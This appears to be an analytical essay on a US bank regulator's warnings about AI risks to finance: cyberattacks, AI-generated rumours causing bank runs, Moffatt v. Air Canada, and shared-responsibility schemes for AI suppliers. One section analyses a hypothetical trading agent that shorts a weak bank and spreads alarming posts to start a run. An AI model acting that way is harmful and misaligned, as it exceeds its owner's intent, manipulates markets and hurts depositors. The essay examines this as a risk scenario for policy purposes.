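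Supervisors can also check whether banks' suppliers are secure. The OCC has legal authority to examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, and often does so jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (OCC, 2026). Policymakers disagree about how hard the agencies should press. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted bank boards and managers to work actively to prevent cyber incidents, but wanted oversight to depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objected to recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank formally, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled risks.

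Of the three AI threats Hsu describes, cyberattacks could most clearly spread through the whole financial system, because banks share so much software and so many suppliers. This is still hypothetical, and the OCC's spring report describes no AI-enabled attack that spread from bank to bank.

### Disinformation and bank runs

In May 2023, an account posing as the news service Bloomberg posted an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon. Russian state-backed media helped spread it, and the stock market fell briefly before people learned the image was fake. Hsu used this as his example of AI-enabled disinformation. He thought the fast spread of information through many decentralized channels was making the financial system more vulnerable to such attacks, and that AI would probably make the problem worse.

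The Pentagon image shows that a fake can move prices before anyone checks it. It is weaker evidence of a threat to financial stability, because prices recovered once the image was exposed as fake. Investors who sold in error lost money to those who bought, and trading continued.

A bank run may not reverse so easily. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. A depositor who knows that a rumor is false may still want to withdraw if other people seem likely to believe it. If enough depositors withdraw, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, and the rumor that it was in trouble comes true. Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to run, but not for balances above the insured limit.

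In a British study, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to produce fake headlines, posts and websites warning that money in the bank was at risk. They polled 500 UK residents on how they would react, according to Tech Monitor. After seeing the material, 33.6 percent said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and another 27.2 percent "somewhat likely". ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025) reported that roughly 80 percent said they were likely to share it. The researchers estimated that every £10 spent on targeted advertisements could move up to £1 million in deposits.

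The last figure is hard to believe. At that rate, £10,000 of advertising could drain £1 billion from a bank, and people who wanted to harm a bank could easily afford to try. The estimate depends on people doing what they told a pollster they would do, but moving money takes more effort than saying so, because it means opening another account or finding somewhere else to put it. People in a real scare would also hear denials from the bank and the authorities, and could check whether insurance covered their savings. A poll of ordinary residents also mostly misses the businesses with large uninsured balances, which have the best reason to withdraw their money.

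The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, classed the scenario as a hazard rather than an incident in its AI monitor entry *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), because no run had taken place. But the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that disinformation made with generative AI could cause flash crashes and bank runs, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

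Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, the usual precedent, were reacting to real news, and the runs that followed hit weaker banks more often than strong ones. A false rumor is therefore most dangerous to a bank that has a real weakness or resembles one already in trouble. AI can be used to produce a rumor at any time, but the rumor will probably cause a run only if depositors are already nervous.

### The agent that starts a bank run

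Hsu's last example was the trading agent that starts bank runs for profit. He called it the "nightmare paperclip/Skynet scenario" for financial stability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the earth into paperclip factories. Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films that turns against humanity. Hsu's agent is much more like the paperclip maker, since it isn't hostile and causes harm by pursuing its goal too literally. It also needs far less ability than either, which is why Hsu found it "uncomfortably plausible".

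For this to happen, the owner has to tell the agent to maximize stock returns, set no limits on how, and give it access to both a brokerage account and social media. This is careless but not far-fetched. Hsu later quoted a student's prompt that gave ChatGPT full control over the size of its positions. A bank would have less excuse, because Hsu wanted a gate before the agent phase, and this use of AI falls in that phase. An obvious precaution is to stop a trading agent from posting, but this may be harder than it sounds if the agent reads the news in a web browser, because it could post from the same browser.

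The agent then only needs to see that a bank's shares fall when its depositors flee. It could also read in a history of finance that the worst stock market crashes are associated with bank runs, and bank runs with bad news, but the plan would work without this knowledge. The pattern is loose, since the crash of October 1987 came without a wave of bank runs, and the runs of March 2023 brought no general crash. Nor does it prove that spreading bad news causes runs, because a bank's losses may cause both the news and the run.

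Next the agent sells the shares short, meaning that it borrows and sells them, then buys them back for less if the price falls. Short selling is routine, but the agent needs a broker that will lend the shares and enough collateral to cover its losses if the price rises first. The damage from a run does not depend on the size of the agent's bet, so the attack could come from an account too small for anyone to watch closely.

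Hsu wrote that the agent would "spread information", which need not be false. Some human short sellers already publish critical research about companies they have bet against. An agent could pick out alarming facts about a weak bank and repeat them through many accounts. The bank would find these harder to rebut than an invented story, and the example of Silicon Valley Bank suggests they would also be more effective.

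Depositors then have to act on what they read, and the British poll is weak evidence that they would. The run must also spread to other banks to endanger the system, and most of the banks that suffered runs in 2023 survived by borrowing. The agent cannot make a sound bank weak, although it can do the trading and posting with existing technology.

The least certain step is that the agent would choose this plan. Hsu described no experiment in which an agent did so. An agent could seek a good return in many simpler ways, and its developer may have trained the underlying model to refuse to manipulate markets. But a plan that very few agents would choose could still matter if millions of people used agents to trade.

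The scenario also undermines Hsu's claim that tools and weapons need different responses. His agent becomes a weapon although no one involved is hostile. The usual defenses against criminals, such as identity checks and software updates, would do little to stop it because it trades through its owner's account and posts under its owner's name. The measures that would help are the ones he recommended for tools: limits on what the agent may do, a gate before it acts alone, and a person accountable for it.

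Whether anyone would apply them depends on who owns the agent. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners covers banks' use of AI in market activities. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's controls under the framework could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A hedge fund or private investor could run the same agent without being examined by the OCC. Other authorities police market manipulation, but the law generally requires them to show intent or recklessness, and this owner intended only to make money on stocks. The authorities might have to argue that giving an agent such an open-ended goal was reckless.

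## Who answers for AI's mistakes: the case for shared responsibility

Hsu wanted a bank to settle who is accountable before it opened a control gate, but banks buy much of their AI from other companies. Hsu thought that the wrong party then tends to answer for mistakes. His argument has five steps:

1. Outcomes improve when the people responsible for them are those most able to affect them.
2. AI providers are the most able to affect what AI does, but they have little responsibility for it.
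3. Contracts and lawsuits alone will not correct this.
4. Cloud computing shows how a provider and its customers can divide their duties.
5. The layers of an AI service, or "AI stack", can be divided in the same way.

The opening premise is close to a well-known principle in the economics of law. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. This supports shifting responsibility to AI providers only if they are the best placed to prevent mistakes, and Hsu's main evidence that they are is a dispute over an airline ticket.

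### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, a year earlier than Hsu's account implies. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date. Its answer linked to a web page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced rate, but the airline refused.

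In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it carelessly gave false information that a customer reasonably relied on. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Hsu was more interested in the airline's defense than in the result. He wrote that the company believed its chatbot was more like a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" than a web page or an employee. He thought this reflected a real difficulty for managers, who can trace a fault in a web page but not in a black-box AI system supplied by others.

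But the phrase is the tribunal adjudicator's paraphrase of the airline's broader argument, introduced with the words "in effect". Air Canada had denied liability for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, without explaining why. That argument also covers human staff, so it does not show that the airline considered its chatbot different from an employee.

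Hsu also assumed that the chatbot ran on another company's large language model. Nothing in the decision supports this, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A spokesperson said the airline had developed it before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility that Air Canada's chatbot matched keywords to prewritten answers, one of which was wrong or out of date.

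If so, the airline could have fixed the mistake by rewriting a sentence. In February 2023 its representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, much as a company would correct a faulty web page.

The case also didn't settle who should ultimately bear the cost. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal decided who owed the customer money. If a supplier had been at fault, the airline could still have tried to recover the money from it. Another law firm, Lenczner Slaght (2024), considered a version of the case where the airline had built on an outside AI platform and defended itself more seriously. Even then, the airline would have had to train the chatbot, so it could have been partly at fault.

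### Who can prevent a mistake

Even if the chatbot had run on a modern language model, the airline would have known its own refund policy, chosen to let a chatbot discuss it, and been able to switch the chatbot off. The model's developer would not have known any of its customers' refund policies. The airline was probably the right party to hold responsible under Hsu's own principle.

In his 2025 article on actionability, Hsu himself gave a reason for sharing responsibility. He pointed out that banks combine language models with document search, filters and outside tools. The model is then "just one of many components impacting outcomes", and the bank or its contractors choose most of the others.

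Still, AI providers can do things that no customer can. If a provider trains a model to invent fewer facts, every chatbot built on it improves. If it changes the model carelessly, a chatbot that passed a bank's tests last month may fail them today. McKenzie (2026) warned in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks were becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and had no real insight into. She urged them to ask their vendors hard questions, but a small bank may have little power to insist on answers.

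Hsu's claim about providers is therefore true of only some mistakes. This weakens the case for shifting all responsibility to providers, but it is a good reason to divide responsibility duty by duty.

### Contracts, lawsuits and insurance

Companies could divide responsibility by contract, or sue their suppliers when something goes wrong. Hsu doubted that this would change much. He pointed to the history of networks, platforms and utilities, citing a textbook by the law professor Morgan Ricks and colleagues, but gave no example. Railroads are a partial example. American shippers could sue a railroad for charging unreasonable rates, but few could afford to, and in 1887 Congress created a commission to regulate the railroads. However, the shippers' main complaint was monopoly pricing, not careless mistakes.

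Hsu also cited Gabriel Weil, a law professor who is much more hopeful about lawsuits. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that AI developers know more than regulators about the dangers of their systems, and that liability gives them a reason to use this knowledge. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil would make developers liable for some harms even when they were careful, as the law already does for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

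Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for or insure. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure could have caused a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk before the worst happens. He would also require developers to carry insurance. Weil and Hsu agree that responsibility should fall on those who can prevent harm, but they disagree about whether courts can assign it that way. Weil's plan would require judges or legislators to change the law, so he is not defending lawsuits as they stand.

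The evidence on contracts supports Hsu's argument. According to figures from the contract-analysis company TermScout, published by Stanford Law School in 2025, 88 percent of AI vendors cap their own liability, while only 38 percent cap the customer's. A common cap is the amount the customer paid in the previous year, which may be far less than a serious failure would cost. The largest banks can negotiate better terms.

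Insurance may not fill the gap. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. An opinion article in American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The increase is so large partly because few companies sold generative AI in 2021.

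Courts have been more willing to let people sue AI suppliers than Hsu expected. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that job applicants could sue a maker of screening software for discrimination, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over a teenager's death could proceed. The defendants included the chatbot's maker and Google, which had allegedly contributed to the underlying technology. Neither ruling found a supplier at fault, and the parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026.

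Lawsuits work best for large losses. Moffatt pursued the airline for 15 months to win C$812, and hardly any bank customer would do that over a $15 fee. Hsu was probably right that private lawsuits are not enough for small, frequent mistakes.

### How the cloud model works

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider no longer controls all of the equipment and software it depends on. When companies first moved to the cloud, many were unsure who was responsible for a security breach. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) explains that providers and customers came to share the responsibility. The provider secures the underlying hardware and the software that divides it among customers, while the customer looks after its own data, settings and user accounts.

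The exact split depends on how much the customer buys:

- Infrastructure as a service: the customer rents bare computing power and storage. It installs and maintains the operating system and everything that runs on it.
- Platform as a service: the provider also runs the operating system and programming tools. The customer writes and secures its own applications.
- Software as a service: the provider runs a finished application, such as email. The customer still decides who may log in and what data to put there.

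The scheme follows Hsu's principle closely, since each side is responsible for what it controls. It also makes faults fairly easy to trace. For example, if a customer leaves a storage folder open to the public, the settings will show it.

Hsu proposed dividing AI into infrastructure, model and application layers. He acknowledged that people would first have to agree on the parts of each layer and the types of arrangement between companies, and he did not try to allocate duties himself.

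### A chatbot that misstates a fee

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a wire transfer costs $15 when it costs $30. The bank bought the chatbot from a software company, which built it on another company's language model and runs it on a cloud service. The cause of the mistake determines who should have prevented it.

| Cause | Who could best prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The bank raised the fee but left the old one in the chatbot's documents | Bank | Update the documents when the fee changes |
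| The chatbot looked up the fee for the wrong type of account | Software company | Test searches for every type of account |
| The cloud service restored an old copy of the fee list after an outage | Cloud provider | Check that backups are current |
| A new version of the model reads fee tables less reliably | Model provider | Announce changes and keep the old version available |
| The model misread the correct document for no clear reason | Uncertain | Uncertain |

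It is hard to decide who should make sure that the model uses correct information correctly. The model provider cannot test every question about every bank's documents. The software company can test many of them, but a slightly different wording may still produce a wrong answer. The bank knows the right fee but cannot repair the model. Responsibility is sometimes unclear in cloud computing too, but an AI model's answer depends on the model, the instructions and the documents together, so several companies may each have contributed to a mistake without any part being plainly broken.

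The software company can avoid errors in fees by programming the chatbot to copy them from a database instead of letting the model write them. This is harder for open-ended questions, such as which account would suit a customer best, and much of a language model's value lies in answering those. For such questions, the companies could agree in advance on how to share losses, without trying to establish fault each time.

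The customer should not have to investigate the companies, whatever they agree among themselves. The simplest arrangement is for the bank to refund the customer at once and then recover its costs from whichever supplier failed. Hsu's proposal is most useful for recovering those costs.

### Banks and their vendors

US bank regulators already hold banks responsible for activities they outsource, under their 2023 guidance on third-party risk management. The replacement they proposed on September 11, 2026 would still make banks liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

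The proposal is less detailed than the 2023 guidance, omitting the lists of factors to consider when negotiating a contract or monitoring a supplier. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks. A bank would concentrate on suppliers whose failure could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material financial harm. The guidance is not yet final and would not be binding. The agencies extended the comment deadline to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

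The agencies could help advance Hsu's idea by recognizing that banks can reduce third-party risk by joining a consortium or a standard-setting organization. Through such a group, small banks could jointly demand terms from an AI provider that none of them could obtain alone, such as notice before it changes a model.

Regulators have also begun to press some suppliers more directly. In late 2025 the OCC asked community banks how far their service providers had created legal risks for them or caused them to break the law, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reported that the agencies wanted more supervision of core providers, which run banks' basic account systems, because some give banks little transparency. In the Consumer Bankers Association's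 *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), banks' trade groups supported the 2023 guidance but wanted regulators to apply its principles fairly to service providers in general as well, because these were gaining market power.

The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners stays closer to the traditional approach. It lists vendor risk as one of 16 components, grouped with testing and internal audit under "Assurance", meaning evidence that controls keep working. Accountability falls under a separate heading, "Oversight", and belongs to the bank. Morrison Foerster explains that the bank's board and senior managers may name the executives accountable for each use of AI. The framework thus treats vendors as something for the bank to check and gives them no duties of their own.

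This is simple, and it gives banks a strong reason to choose suppliers carefully. But it does little to correct the mismatch that troubled Hsu. If the few companies that make the leading models all refuse to share information or accept liability, a bank can only agree to their terms or do without those models.

### Who has drafted a division of duties

Hsu suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could draft the framework with its consortium of more than 280 organizations. As a precedent, he pointed to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group that has developed technical standards for the internet since 1986.

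The precedent is weaker than it looks. The internet's core protocols were already in use by 1983, before the task force existed. More importantly, engineers who write a communication standard mostly want the same thing, because a computer that ignores the standard cannot connect. But companies dividing liability have opposing interests, since any duty one company avoids falls on another.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to voluntary standards and national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That September, Hsu still wrote in his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that whether or how the cloud model might apply to AI "warrants consideration".

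Industry groups have since drafted some of a shared responsibility framework. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, approved its first version in May 2026. Its announcement, *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), describes the problem much as Hsu did: after a failure, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

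The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform and model provider. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, highlights the framework's main rule that each activity has exactly one accountable party, so "shared" is not acceptable as a final answer.

The additions to Hsu's three layers are useful because an outdated fee list is a fault in the information, and letting a chatbot quote fees is a decision about business use. But they also put more duties on the customer's side. The rule of one accountable party would end arguments over the unexplained misreading in the table above, most likely by making the bank accountable. That would be clear, but it would not achieve Hsu's aim of moving responsibility toward the provider.

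Another industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance, has written separate guidance for each role. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that develop and distribute models, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers those that build products on them. Both go through 18 areas of control. These documents show that responsibility for much of the AI stack can be divided on paper, but they do not by themselves penalize anyone who neglects a duty.

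### Three ways to enforce it

Hsu offered three models for enforcement. One is a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. An AI equivalent would need a similar law, or the companies with the most to lose could stay out.

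Another is a payment network such as Nacha, which sets the rules for direct deposits and other transfers between US bank accounts. Banks agree to the rules to use the network, and the rules determine which bank bears the loss from an unauthorized payment. These rules are enforced by contract, which Hsu thought insufficient on its own. This works for payments because every bank accepts the same terms and none can do without access. AI has no single such network, although large banks could refuse to buy from providers that reject common terms.

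His last model is the United Kingdom's treatment of authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The current rules took effect in October 2024, four months after Hsu spoke. The victim's bank must refund most losses of up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. Customers who were grossly negligent may get nothing. The split follows Hsu's principle because it gives the receiving bank much more reason than before to stop criminals from opening accounts.

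The scheme has helped victims more clearly than it has reduced fraud. In its first months, victims recovered well over 80 percent of the money lost in covered cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. But UK Finance, the banking trade body, reported that total losses from this type of fraud rose about 12 percent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, even though the number of cases fell. The total includes some payments outside the scheme, and losses might have risen further without it. Many of these scams start on social media, and the scheme does not make the platforms pay.

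Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns specific duties to banks and telephone companies for certain phishing scams, in which criminals trick people into giving away their login details. For example, a bank must send alerts about risky account activity, and a telephone company must filter out some scam messages. A bank that fails in its duties bears the loss. If only the telephone company fails, it bears the loss, and if neither fails, the customer does. The framework does not cover victims deceived into making a payment themselves, as in many deepfake frauds.

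Singapore's approach is closer to the cloud model because it assigns responsibility according to who failed to do what. The British approach fits the misread fee better because a fixed split does not require anyone to find out why the mistake happened. A bank and its AI suppliers could agree to share the cost of such errors in set proportions, and change those proportions if one side had more control than expected.

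### From fraud to AI safety

Early in the speech, Hsu suggested shared responsibility as a starting point for "fraud, scams, and ransomware attacks". By the end he recommended it for "AI safety", a much wider problem. A fraud loss has a victim, an amount and usually a payment that investigators can trace. A trading agent that sets off a bank run might harm thousands of people with no connection to its owner or developer, and the losses could exceed what either can pay. A fixed split of refunds offers little help with harms of that size, which Weil designed his punitive damages to address.

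The cloud model does not fit fraud and ransomware well either. It divides duties among companies that jointly provide a service, so it suits AI that a bank buys as a tool. When a criminal uses AI to attack a bank, the AI's developer may have no contract with the bank and no way of knowing about the attack. If the criminal downloaded the model and runs it on their own computer, the developer cannot switch it off. Making such a developer share the losses would require a law, and lawmakers would have to decide how much the developer could have done to prevent the misuse before releasing the model.
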